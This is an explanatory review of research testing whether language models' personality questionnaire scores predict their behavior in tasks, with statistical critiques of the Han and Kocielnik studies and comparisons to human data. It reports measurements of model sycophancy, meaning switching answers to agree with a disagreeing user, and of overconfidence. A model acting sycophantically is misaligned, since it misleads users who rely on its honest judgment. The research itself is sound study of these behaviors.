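# Whether Language Models' Questionnaire Trait Correlations Predict Correlations in Their Behavior

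## What is being compared, and what human studies lead one to expect

Researchers have given personality questionnaires written for people to dozens of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They scored the answers for traits such as agreeableness or neuroticism and found that the scores correlate with one another, sometimes in patterns seen in human data. These scores would be useful if they predicted behavior. An auditor could use a model's answers to predict how it will handle money or risk, or what it will do when it has an opportunity to lie. A developer who wants a more agreeable model could use the correlations to see what else is likely to change.

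Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, start from an earlier finding that models' personality scores fail to predict their choices in tasks. They also point out that broad personality scores only weakly predict specific acts in people. A weak result from a model therefore means little until we know how well the same kind of questionnaire predicts human behavior.

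### From answers to scores

A model's self-report consists of its answers to questionnaire items about itself, usually ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most studies of models use the Big Five traits: openness (interest in ideas and imagination), conscientiousness (order, effort and caution), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (a cooperative rather than selfish disposition) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood). A rival scheme, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. People high in honesty-humility treat others fairly even when they could exploit them without fear of retaliation.

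The trait score is the average of the answers to the items meant to measure one trait, after reversing the answers to items worded in the opposite direction. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) gives two items for conscientiousness, one about liking to tidy up and one about jumping into things without thinking. Agreeing with the second item counts against conscientiousness, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second gets 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, which average to a trait score of 4. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, which average to 3, the midpoint of the scale.

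That correction protects against response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, but only if the questionnaire has enough reversed items. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a neuroticism scale that was close to balanced, with 33 forward items and 27 reversed ones. Many other instruments have few or no reversed items, and on those a habit of agreeing can't be distinguished from a high level of the trait.

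A behavioral measure is a score based on what the respondent does in a task. In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards one at a time, gaining a little from most of them and losing a lot from a few, and the measure of risk-taking is the number of cards turned. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say, and the measure is the amount given away. A language model plays such games in text. Yeh and colleagues, for instance, have the model state its decision in a fixed format that a program can read. Self-report and behavior are therefore both text in this research, but a questionnaire answer describes the model, while a task answer chooses an option.

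Predictive validity is the correlation between a trait score and a behavior it should predict. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common. A validity of 0.20 therefore leaves 96% of the variation in the behavior unexplained.

### Factor analysis

The inventory that Meyer and colleagues used has 300 items, which gives 44,850 correlations between pairs of items, too many to read one by one. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce most of these correlations. The following example uses invented correlations, few enough to check by hand.

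| | Sociability | Talkativeness | Curiosity | Imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Talkativeness | 0.63 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Curiosity | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Imagination | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 1 |

Two dimensions, F and G, are enough to account for the correlations among sociability, talkativeness, curiosity and imagination. Suppose that sociability correlates at 0.9 with F and talkativeness at 0.7, that curiosity and imagination each correlate at 0.8 with G, and that F and G correlate at 0.2. Multiplying the correlations along the path between two scores gives the correlation between those scores. Sociability and talkativeness are connected through F, so their correlation is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Sociability and curiosity are connected through both F and G, so their correlation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.14. The correlation of a score with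 its dimension is called its loading, and the dimensions and loadings together make up the factor structure.

An analyst would probably name F extraversion and G openness. These names are interpretations, because factor analysis only groups scores that rise and fall together, whatever the cause. Meyer and colleagues note that a response bias can produce a factor just as a real trait can. A factor structure also describes how respondents in a group differ from one another, not the internal structure of any one respondent.

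### Three correlations that share a name

In human studies, correlations are across people, but in studies of language models they can be across models, runs of a single model, or changes made to a model. "Agreeableness correlates with sharing" is a different claim in each case.

A correlation across models uses one pair of numbers from each model. Meyer and colleagues calculate correlations this way across 46 open-source and 10 proprietary models. If agreeableness and sharing correlate across models, models that score higher on agreeableness in the questionnaire tend to share more, which would help a buyer choose among them. But many models come from the same few developers and have overlapping training text, so 56 models probably provide less independent information than 56 unrelated people would.

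A correlation within one model uses many pairs of numbers from that model, collected under slightly different conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues vary the temperature (how random each word choice is), the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), and get about 54 observations per model. The correlation indicates whether the model acts more cautiously on runs where it describes itself as more cautious.

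The correlation within models can even have the opposite sign to the correlation across models. For example, three models might have average caution scores of 2, 3 and 4 and turn over an average of 10, 15 and 20 cards, perhaps because the more capable models describe themselves as careful and also work out that the deck is favorable. Higher caution scores would then go with more cards across the models, but within each model, the runs with higher caution scores could still be the ones with fewer cards.

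Measuring a correlation between changes requires an edit, meaning any deliberate change to a model's trait, whether by prompt, by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by intervention on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). The researcher measures all the scores before and after the edit and records the differences. Over many edits, or over many models that receive the same edit, the researcher can then test whether a large change in one score goes with a large change in another. A change in a trait or behavior that the edit did not target is called spillover. Yeh and colleagues run one model under two contrasting prompts, combine the two sets of next-word probabilities in adjustable proportions, and measure how the trait score changes. If the extraversion score rises when they adjust the proportions to increase extraversion, the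 edit works, but measuring spillover also requires scoring the other four traits.

### Why a correlated trait can stay where it is

Developers who want to forecast spillover usually have only the correlations across models to go on, and these can mislead them badly. Suppose that companies differ in how hard they train their models to sound warm and diligent. Call the amount of that training W, and suppose it raises both the agreeableness score A and the conscientiousness score C:

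A = W + a

C = W + c

Here a and c stand for everything else that affects each score, and they are unrelated to W and to each other. Let W have a variance of 0.6 and a and c each have a variance of 0.4. Both scores then have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6 across models.

An engineer now adds a prompt that makes one model blunt and competitive, lowering a by one point. Agreeableness falls by one point and conscientiousness does not change. A colleague forecasting from the 0.6 would have expected conscientiousness to fall by 0.6. If the engineer had instead cut back the warmth training and lowered W by one point, both scores would have fallen by one point, and the same forecast would have been too small. The correlation across models is identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell which kind of edit the prompt will be.

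A common cause can still be useful for prediction. If W also made models share more in the dictator game, the agreeableness score would predict sharing reasonably well, as long as nobody changed the model between the questionnaire and the game. Kocielnik and colleagues call this common-cause coupling: a stable state of the model shapes both its self-report and its behavior. Such coupling is enough to predict the behavior of an unchanged model, but predicting the effect of an edit also requires knowing where in the coupling the edit acts.

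### The arithmetic of a weak chain

Correlated traits also imply surprisingly little about correlated behavior. Take two trait scores T₁ and T₂ that correlate at ρ. Each predicts one behavior, with validities v₁ and v₂. With every variable rescaled to a variance of 1,

B₁ = v₁T₁ + e₁

B₂ = v₂T₂ + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ collect all the influences on each behavior other than its trait. If these leftovers are unrelated to the traits and to each other, the correlation between the behaviors is the product along the path, just as in the factor table: v₁ × ρ × v₂. For two traits that correlate at 0.6 and validities of 0.2, it is

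0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024.

A study would need roughly 13,600 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.024 (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2) at the 5% significance level. Raising the correlation between the traits from 0.6 to 1 would increase the implied correlation between the behaviors only to 0.04. Validity has a larger effect because it enters the calculation twice. If both validities were 0.47 instead of 0.2, the implied correlation would be about 0.13, which a study could detect with about 450 observations. Predicting one trait's behavior from the other trait's score involves only one validity, so the implied correlation is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

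All of these figures assume that the two behaviors share no cause apart from the correlated traits. That is a strong assumption, and for most pairs of tasks it is probably false. If the leftovers correlate at r, the correlation between the behaviors becomes

v₁ρv₂ + r√(1 − v₁²)√(1 − v₂²),

which for validities of 0.2 is 0.024 + 0.96r. A leftover correlation of only 0.1 adds 0.096, four times what the traits contribute. As r runs over its whole range, the correlation between the behaviors runs from −0.94 to 0.98. The chain therefore gives the traits' contribution to the link between two behaviors and puts almost no limit on the link that a researcher will observe.

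*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) reports that people's behavior in one economic game correlates at around 0.40 with their behavior in another, and that honesty-humility correlates with behavior in such games at 0.20 on average. A single trait that correlates at 0.20 with behavior in both games would produce a correlation of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 between them, a tenth of the observed figure. The rest must have other causes, such as other traits, beliefs about the other players, or habits of reading the instructions. Language models may have additional shared causes, such as a preference for whichever option is labeled A. A strong correlation between a model's behaviors in two tasks may therefore have very little to do with its trait scores.

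### How well questionnaires predict what people do

According to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary of the human literature, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed about 0.20. Big Five questionnaire items deliberately leave out context because a trait should hold across situations, so they are only loosely related to behavior in any one situation.

The most thorough test of that ceiling for cooperation is by Thielmann and colleagues, who pooled 770 studies, with 3,523 effects, relating 51 traits to behavior in six economic games. Nearly all the trait measures were self-reports, and in 72% of the games players earned real rewards that depended on their choices. Honesty-humility had the highest correlation of any Big Five or HEXACO trait, at 0.20, followed by Big Five agreeableness at 0.12 and openness at 0.07. Conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism had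 correlations of essentially zero. These values are corrected for measurement error, and without the correction honesty-humility drops to 0.17 and agreeableness to 0.10. The largest value for any of the 51 traits was 0.26, for social value orientation, the weight that people give to others' outcomes. Psychologists measure that trait with hypothetical choices about dividing money, so part of the 0.26 is a correlation between behavior in two similar games. *Personality and prosocial behavior*, a smaller meta-analysis of 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations, also found positive associations for agreeableness and openness and none for the other Big Five traits.

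The averages hide a good deal of variation between games.

| Decision | Honesty-humility | Big Five agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: how much to give to someone with no say | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Trust game, second player: how much of an enlarged gift to return | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Social dilemmas: whether to bear a cost that benefits the group | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Trust game, first player: how much to send in hope of a return | 0.11 | 0.09 |
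| Ultimatum game, proposer: how much to offer someone who can refuse | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ultimatum game, responder: whether to accept an offer | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Thielmann and colleagues predicted the pattern for honesty-humility in advance. They expected the trait to correlate with behavior when a player can safely exploit someone else, as a dictator can, but not when the player is a responder, who has nobody to exploit. The type of game accounted for 71% of the variation in the honesty-humility correlations. If a language model's honesty-humility score did not correlate with its decisions as an ultimatum responder, that would match the human result.

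Questions about a specific act predict behavior much better than questions about general traits. The Theory of Planned Behavior predicts an act from a person's stated intention to perform it, attitude toward it, perceived social norm and perceived control over it. A questionnaire built on the theory has an item about intending to flip cards carefully in this card game instead of one about being a cautious person. Kocielnik and colleagues put the human correlation between intention and behavior at about 0.47. In the standard review, *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, Armitage and Conner (2001) combined 185 studies and found that the theory as a whole accounts for 27% of the variance in behavior, equivalent to a correlation of 0.52.

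That estimate somewhat overstates how well the theory predicts behavior, because in many of the studies people reported their own behavior. Armitage and Conner found that the theory explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behavior and 21% in observed or recorded behavior. The 21% corresponds to a correlation of 0.46 for all the theory's components together. Researchers score a model's behavior from the task itself, so the figure for observed behavior is the fairer comparison.

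The gap between questionnaire answers and behavior is widest for risk-taking. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin who spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking: 22 questionnaire scores, nine behavioral measures from tasks such as the Columbia Card Task, and eight reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. On average, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.06 with the behavioral measures, 0.13 with the reports of risky habits, and 0.20 with one another.

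The results of Frey and colleagues cast at least as much doubt on the behavioral tasks as on people's knowledge of how much risk they take. The behavioral measures correlated with each other at only 0.08, and with reports of real-life habits at 0.03. When 109 participants repeated the battery six months later, questionnaire scores correlated with their earlier values at 0.68 and behavioral measures at 0.46. The later *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also reports considerably lower stability for the behavioral ones. Such noise lowers correlations but cannot explain the whole gap. With stabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, a perfect underlying relation would produce a correlation of about 0.56, and the observed figure is 0.06. The gap remained when Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation for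 unreliability.

Their factor analysis showed the same pattern. A general factor of risk preference accounted for a substantial part of the variance in several questionnaires and reports of risky habits, but for little or none in the tasks. The factor's stability over six months was 0.85, higher than that of nearly every individual measure. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have found a coherent, stable, easily named factor, and would have had no indication that it barely predicts how many cards a person turns over. A tidy factor structure in a model's self-reports should therefore not by itself count as evidence that those reports predict the model's behavior.

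Correlations as small as those found in people are also hard to detect in a small sample of models. If a broad trait had a true correlation of 0.20 with behavior across models, a sample of 56 models showing exactly that correlation would give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.44, which includes zero. A null result from a sample of that size is therefore compatible with models being as predictable from their trait scores as people are. A correlation of 0.6 between a broad trait and one act would be well above the human range, and researchers would want to check whether the same prompt contained instructions for both the model's self-description and its play before crediting the questionnaire.

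## Big Five scores against five behavioral measures in twelve models

Kocielnik and colleagues set out to explain a negative result reported by largely the same researchers. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 18 language models and put 12 of them through tasks adapted from psychology. They concluded that trait scores do not reliably predict what the models do. The headline figures are the same in the version posted on September 3, 2025 and the revision two days later, and the abstract is the same in the 2026 listing for ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

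### Steadier and more correlated self-reports

Six of the 18 models are base models, which have only learned to continue text. Another six are instruction-tuned versions of those base models, trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. Both groups are small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other six are larger instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

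Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals. It rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5 and replied with only the number. Han and colleagues presented every item 27 times, running it three times at each of three temperatures under each of three system prompts (a blank one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions").

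Instruction tuning significantly reduced the variation in scores on every trait except agreeableness. The size of the reduction is unclear because Han and colleagues give 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation in their introduction, but 60–66% in the caption of the figure that shows it.

Traits also correlated more strongly in the tuned models. In a regression of self-regulation on the Big Five, all five traits were significant in the tuned models, with a negative coefficient for neuroticism and positive ones for the rest. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significant, with coefficients about three-fifths as large. Most of this resembles human data, but extraversion had the largest coefficient in the tuned models, and its relation to self-control in people is mixed. Each regression pools 27 runs from each of six models, so it mixes differences between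 models with differences between runs. One or two unusual models could therefore account for much of the pattern.

### Five measures from four tasks

The measure of risk-taking is a one-question version of the Columbia Card Task. The prompt includes a description of 32 face-down cards, with the number of winning and losing cards and the points for each. The game ends at the first losing card. The model replies with the number of cards it will turn over.

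The prompt also includes an instruction to maximize total points, which makes the task partly an arithmetic problem. Suppose that 31 cards win 10 points each and one card loses 100 (invented values). With k cards left, including the losing one, the next card wins 10 points with probability (k − 1)/k and loses 100 with probability 1/k. Turning it raises the expected score only if 10(k − 1) > 100, or k > 11, so a player who maximizes expected points turns 21 cards. A model that works this out will answer 21 whether it describes itself as bold or timid. If it gets the arithmetic wrong, it will miss 21 for reasons unrelated to risk.

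A text version of the Implicit Association Test measures social bias. The model gets a list of words such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile" and writes one of two group names, for instance Black or White, next to each. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. The human test relies on reaction times, which a language model does not have. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapts a related association test for 24 models, treats such scores as explicit associations between words, not as unconscious attitudes, and the same caution applies here.

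Han and colleagues take two measures of what they call honesty from one quiz. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10; half of the questions contain made-up entities. The first measure, overconfidence, is confidence minus accuracy. The second, inconsistency, is the difference between the model's first confidence rating and the one it gives when shown its own answer and asked again. Neither measures lying, since a model could have an accurate estimate of how reliable its answers are and still deceive a user about them. The inconsistency measure is also flawed because only the second prompt includes an instruction to answer 0 if the model doesn't know, so a model that follows both prompts can look inconsistent.

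The last measure is conformity, which Han and colleagues call sycophancy. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer. It then sees the same dilemma with a comment from the user, who thinks the opposite answer is more ethical. The score is how often the model switches its answer. The procedure has no control condition in which the model answers twice without a comment, so some switches may come from random variation in its answers.

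### Significant associations with no consistent direction

Han and colleagues regressed each behavioral measure on the trait scores of the 12 instruction-tuned models, adjusting for temperature and system prompt. They compared the sign of each coefficient with the direction expected from human studies. In the table, the symbol before the slash is the expected direction ("?" where the human evidence is unclear), and the number after it is the coefficient for all 12 models together. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The measures have different units, so coefficients are not comparable between rows.

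| Higher score means | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cards turned | + / −0.43 | − / 0.76 | + / −0.66 | − / −0.96 | ? / −0.79 | − / 0.01 |
| More biased word sorting | − / −0.08* | − / −0.05 | + / 0.03 | − / 0.03 | + / 0.06 | − / 0.00* |
| More overconfidence | − / 1.80 | − / 3.75* | + / 1.06 | − / −0.75 | + / 2.12 | − / −0.15* |
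| More inconsistent confidence | − / −1.56 | − / 1.17 | − / −0.15 | − / −3.48* | + / −3.06* | − / −0.04 |
| More conformity | − / −4.70* | ? / −6.42* | + / 1.13 | + / 0.91 | + / −5.41* | + / −0.04 |

No trait significantly predicts how many cards the models turn. Higher self-reported conscientiousness is associated with more overconfidence, the opposite of what Han and colleagues expected from people. Some of the small coefficients combine large, opposite effects in different models. The coefficient for agreeableness and conformity is −10.46 among the six small tuned models and 6.61 among the six large ones, both significant, but 0.91 when all twelve are pooled.

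Testing six traits against five measures in each of twelve models gives 360 associations. About 24% of these (roughly 86) were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 18 at the usual 5% threshold. Of the significant associations, 52% (about 45) ran in the direction found in humans. Questionnaire scores and behavior therefore varied together more often than expected by chance, but the direction matched human findings no more often than expected by chance.

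To compare models, Han and colleagues scored each coefficient 1 if its sign matched the human direction and 0 if it did not, then averaged the scores. Each model had 28 coefficients, not counting the two pairs marked "?" in the table. Qwen3-235B scored 82% (23 of 28), GPT-4o 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models between 43% and 50%. The averages by trait ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Only Qwen3-235B had a confidence interval that excluded 50%.

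This scoring ignores each coefficient's size and uncertainty. A model with 28 tiny coefficients, all with the right sign, would score 100% even though its questionnaire answers were useless for forecasting. If a model instead had three strong, correct relationships and 25 coefficients of pure noise, it would score about 55%, which would hide the three useful relationships. The 28 signs are also not independent, because the traits correlate and all six coefficients for a task use the same task scores. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence than 23 heads in 28 coin tosses, and it is also the best of the 12 models' results. It would justify running Qwen3-235B again, but it doesn't establish that self-reports become accurate in large models.

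### Personas that change the questionnaire

Han and colleagues then replaced the neutral system prompt with a persona, a short description of a character who is, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" or "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". They used three prompt templates with three sets of adjectives for each trait. The models filled in both questionnaires again, and repeated the conformity task with the agreeable persona and the card task with the self-regulated one.

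A logistic regression uses the scores from a run to predict whether that run had the persona or the default prompt. A coefficient of β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of the persona by e^β. With the agreeable persona, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the template. At 3.95, the value that Han and colleagues highlight, each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 52. The coefficient for conformity was between −0.05 and 0.32, and even 0.32 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. With the self-regulated persona, the coefficient for self-reported self-regulation was between 2.2 and 2.9. The coefficient for cards turned was between −0.14 and 0.20 and was never significant.

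The personas had a large effect on self-reports and at most a small one on these two behaviors. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Many questionnaire items nearly repeat the adjectives in the persona, but the card task gives a disciplined player no reason to turn fewer cards. The instruction is to maximize points, so discipline would mean calculating the best number. An agreeable character can also hold firm on a moral question when the prompt asks for the most ethical answer.

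The persona experiment is also an early test of whether trait correlations predict spillover. In the earlier regression, self-regulation had a negative coefficient for neuroticism and positive coefficients for the other four Big Five traits. A developer relying on those results would expect a self-regulated persona to lower neuroticism and raise scores on the other four traits.

| Trait | Coefficient in the earlier regression of self-regulation | Coefficient when predicting the self-regulated persona |
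|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 12.32 | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Openness | 15.23 | −2.8 to −2.2 |
| Agreeableness | 11.36 | −1.8 to −1.1 |
| Extraversion | 23.33 | small, often not significant |
| Neuroticism | −16.27 | small, often not significant |

Only conscientiousness matches the prediction, and its coefficient is larger than self-regulation's. Extraversion, which earlier had the strongest relation to self-regulation, has a coefficient near zero. Han and colleagues describe the negative coefficients for openness and agreeableness as reductions in those traits, but the coefficients come from a regression on all six traits at once, in which a trait's score can rise and its coefficient can still be negative.

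A case with two traits shows how. Suppose that conscientiousness and openness correlate at ρ = 0.6 both with and without the persona, and that the persona raises conscientiousness by 3 standard deviations and openness by 1. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions, the coefficients are

conscientiousness: (3 − 0.6 × 1) / (1 − 0.6²) = 3.75

openness: (1 − 0.6 × 3) / (1 − 0.6²) = −1.25.

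Openness went up, but its coefficient is negative. A rise of 3 in conscientiousness ordinarily goes with a rise of 1.8 in openness, but openness rose by only 1. Among runs with equal conscientiousness, those with lower openness are therefore more likely to have had the persona.

The negative coefficients in the experiment can mean that openness and agreeableness fell, or that they rose less than their correlations with the other traits would imply. In either case, the correlations predicted the persona's effect poorly. A developer would need to compare average scores before and after adding the persona to tell whether making the model more disciplined had made it less agreeable.

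### How fair the comparison with people is

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so we should expect few significant results. Weak correlations are a less convincing explanation for the sign-matching result. With a true correlation of only 0.10, about 69% of samples of 27 people would show the right sign, and with 0.15 about 77% would. Han and colleagues found the right sign 54% of the time, averaged over six traits.

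That calculation treats 27 runs of one model as if they were 27 people, but the runs differ only in system prompt, temperature and chance. Instruction tuning has also made the answers steadier, which leaves even less variation between runs to correlate.

The models also answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations. Each combination of system prompt and temperature has three questionnaire runs and three card-task runs, and any pairing between them is arbitrary. Even a model with a perfectly consistent character would therefore show no correlation within a combination. A correlation could arise only from differences between prompts and temperatures, and the regression's adjustments remove part of those differences. The 27 runs contain only nine combinations, which may also explain why so many associations were significant in no particular direction. Kocielnik and colleagues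 later made a related criticism. Because earlier work used separate sessions and loosely matched contexts, they argued, it could not tell whether models lack coherence or the experiments were unable to detect it. Their own study asks about narrower intentions, partly within a single conversation.

An auditor choosing among models would care more about the correlation across models. Han and colleagues plot the average trait and task scores of their 12 models but do not report correlations between those averages. Twelve models would be too few to estimate such a correlation precisely, because an observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.42 to 0.69.

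The human side of the comparison is also weak, because Han and colleagues did not give these tasks to people. They took the expected directions from published studies, some of which are about something else. To support the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, they cite research on job interviews and a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. For stereotyping, they cite work on stereotype threat, which concerns the people a stereotype targets, not those who hold it. They expect self-regulation to increase sycophancy because flattery takes effort, but the experiments they describe found that people with depleted self-control flatter clumsily, not that they flatter less. For risk, Frey and colleagues found that people's questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.06 with tasks of this kind, so a human sample might well have failed the card test too.

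### Reasoning models and tasks that people have validated

Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They proposed that future work test whether the gap between self-reports and behavior also appears in these models.

*Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a blog post by haliseker that has not been peer reviewed, repeated the conformity test with two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It used the same 27 conditions, the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and 52 moral dilemmas. Agreeableness correlated with conformity at −0.023 in one model and −0.020 in the other, and no other trait predicted conformity. The Llama-based model scored higher on agreeableness in the questionnaire (3.55 against 3.31) but switched its answer less often (11.9% against 31.2%).

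These results agree with Han and colleagues' but add little evidence. A correlation of −0.02 over 27 conditions has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.36, which includes any correlation that broad traits show in people, and the design has the same problem of separate conversations. The more useful finding is that some dilemmas had a switch rate of 100% and others 0%, and the high rates occurred where the model had given inconsistent answers before any user disagreed. The conformity score therefore depends heavily on how undecided a model is about particular dilemmas, which no agreeableness item measures.

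Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) addressed the weak human baseline in *ActTraitBench*. They wrote short scenarios, each aimed at one narrow component of a Big Five trait, such as anxiety or trust, and tested them on human participants. They revised or replaced scenarios until they had 11 in which people's behavior correlated significantly with their questionnaire answers. The correlations range from 0.21 to 0.54, in samples of 47 or 94 people. Selecting scenarios over three rounds probably inflates these correlations, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and they have not yet tested the final set on new participants. In each scenario, a respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99 and explains the choice, and GPT-5.4 uses both the number and the explanation to rate the respondent on the trait from 1 to 5.

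Across 14 mostly newer models, Yang and colleagues measured the gap between self-report and behavior as the average squared difference on that 1–5 scale. The human average was 0.445, and 11 of the models exceeded it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of 1.541, partly because it rated its own neuroticism at 1.44 while its behavior scored 3.23. This is compatible with the 82% that Han and colleagues found for the non-reasoning model, because they measured whether the two scores rise and fall together. Understating neuroticism by the same amount in every run would not affect that result. The gap measure can also mislead. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of only 0.189 because nearly all its scores were close to the midpoint.

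Yang and colleagues also gave the models personas, with a target score of 4 for a high trait and 2 for a low one. In 12 of the 14 models, behavior ended up further from the target than self-reports did, which agrees with Han and colleagues. But the personas still moved behavior closer to the target in all 14 models. The models' average distances from the target were between 0.32 and 0.92 points, with a median of 0.56, whereas a score that didn't change with the persona would average at least 1 point from the two targets. Some of that movement may be in the written explanations, where a model can express its assigned character whatever number it picks. Even so, Han and colleagues probably found so little behavioral change in good part because of the two tasks they chose.

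## Stated intentions against broad traits, in one conversation and in two

Han and colleagues asked about broad traits and ran the tasks in separate conversations from the questionnaire, and either choice may explain their null result. Kocielnik and colleagues varied both. They gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, either a Big Five questionnaire or items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. The models did the tasks in the same conversation or in a new one. The tasks were versions of those in the earlier study: the card game, moral dilemmas with a disagreeing user, a quiz with confidence ratings, and the word sorting that measures implicit bias.

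### Questions about a strategy

For the card game, the two kinds of questionnaire compare as follows.

| | Theory of Planned Behavior | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Sample item | "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" (for 20 rounds of the card game) | "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" |
| Full set | 13 items on attitude, perceived norm, perceived control and intention, rated 1 to 7 | 44 items on five traits, rated 1 to 5 |
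| Versions | Two, one for each of two opposite strategies | One |
| Matching behavior | How closely the play follows the strategy in the items | How many cards the model turns over |

The opposite of the loss-averse strategy is a gain-seeking one. For the dilemmas, the strategies are independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. For word sorting, they are unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting. For the quiz, which Kocielnik and colleagues call an honesty task, they are "calibrated confidence" and "keep confidence stable". These two are not opposites, since a well-calibrated model may have no reason to change its confidence. No prompt includes an instruction to act on the model's answers.

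Kocielnik and colleagues ran each of the 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt once with each strategy, which gave 54 observations per model and task. They correlated the model's ratings with an alignment score from 0 to 1, which measures how closely its behavior followed the strategy it had just rated.

In a single conversation, the pooled correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit bias task, which is close to the 0.47 reported for intention and behavior in people. Attitude toward the strategy correlated with behavior at 0.67 on the quiz. Stated intention correlated with behavior at 0.47 on conformity, 0.22 on the card task and −0.59 on implicit bias. Models differed widely, even within one company's range. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53.

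The Big Five traits barely predicted the models' behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues picked two traits per task and an expected direction for each, which gives 88 correlations across the 11 models. Three were significant, slightly fewer than chance would produce, and only one was in the expected direction. On every task except implicit bias, the best trait had an average correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07.

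### One comparison repeated 27 times

The figures for the Theory of Planned Behavior are weaker evidence than they look. In the plots for conformity, the quiz and implicit bias, the observations form two separate clusters, one for each strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations on these tasks come from the difference between the clusters, not from a gradual relation within either.

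Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6.5 and its intention to defer at 4 (invented ratings). It then follows the first strategy on every dilemma and the second on 43% of them. If all 27 settings give nearly the same two pairs of numbers, the correlation across the 54 observations is close to 1. But those observations amount to only one finding, that the model more closely followed the strategy it had rated higher. This would happen by chance half the time, and the repetition would make the correlation look highly significant whether it was positive or negative.

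The individual correlations fit this account. Excluding implicit bias, there are 64, of which 33 are significantly positive and nine significantly negative. If the 54 observations were independent and the true correlations zero, we would expect only one or two significant negatives. Kocielnik and colleagues report a success rate 21 times the rate expected by chance, but that comparison also assumes independent observations. The ratio of 33 positives to nine negatives still favors a positive link, but much less strongly than the 21-fold figure suggests.

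Kocielnik and colleagues also ran a check to remove response bias. For each setting, they subtracted one strategy's rating from the other's, did the same for the raw behavior, and correlated the two differences. The correlation for intention rose to 0.46 on the card task and fell to −0.02 on conformity. They take the first result as confirmation and the second as a sign that the conformity link does not hold within matched settings.

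However, this check can miss a perfect relationship. Let I_L and I_G be the stated intentions to follow the loss-averse and gain-seeking strategies, and let C_L and C_G be the cards turned after each questionnaire. If stronger intentions always lead to closer adherence, then

C_L = m − bI_L

C_G = m + bI_G

where m is the model's usual number of cards and b is positive. The difference in cards is −b(I_L + I_G), and its covariance with I_L − I_G is

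−b(Var(I_L) − Var(I_G)).

This is zero whenever the two ratings vary equally, no matter how well each intention predicts play. We therefore can't use the 0.46 to confirm the card result or the −0.02 to refute the conformity result.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a gradual relation within each cluster only in the card task. Its correlation of 0.22 is the lowest of the three positive ones, but it comes closest to what human studies measure, which is whether people with stronger intentions act on them more.

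### Implicit bias and the choice of constructs

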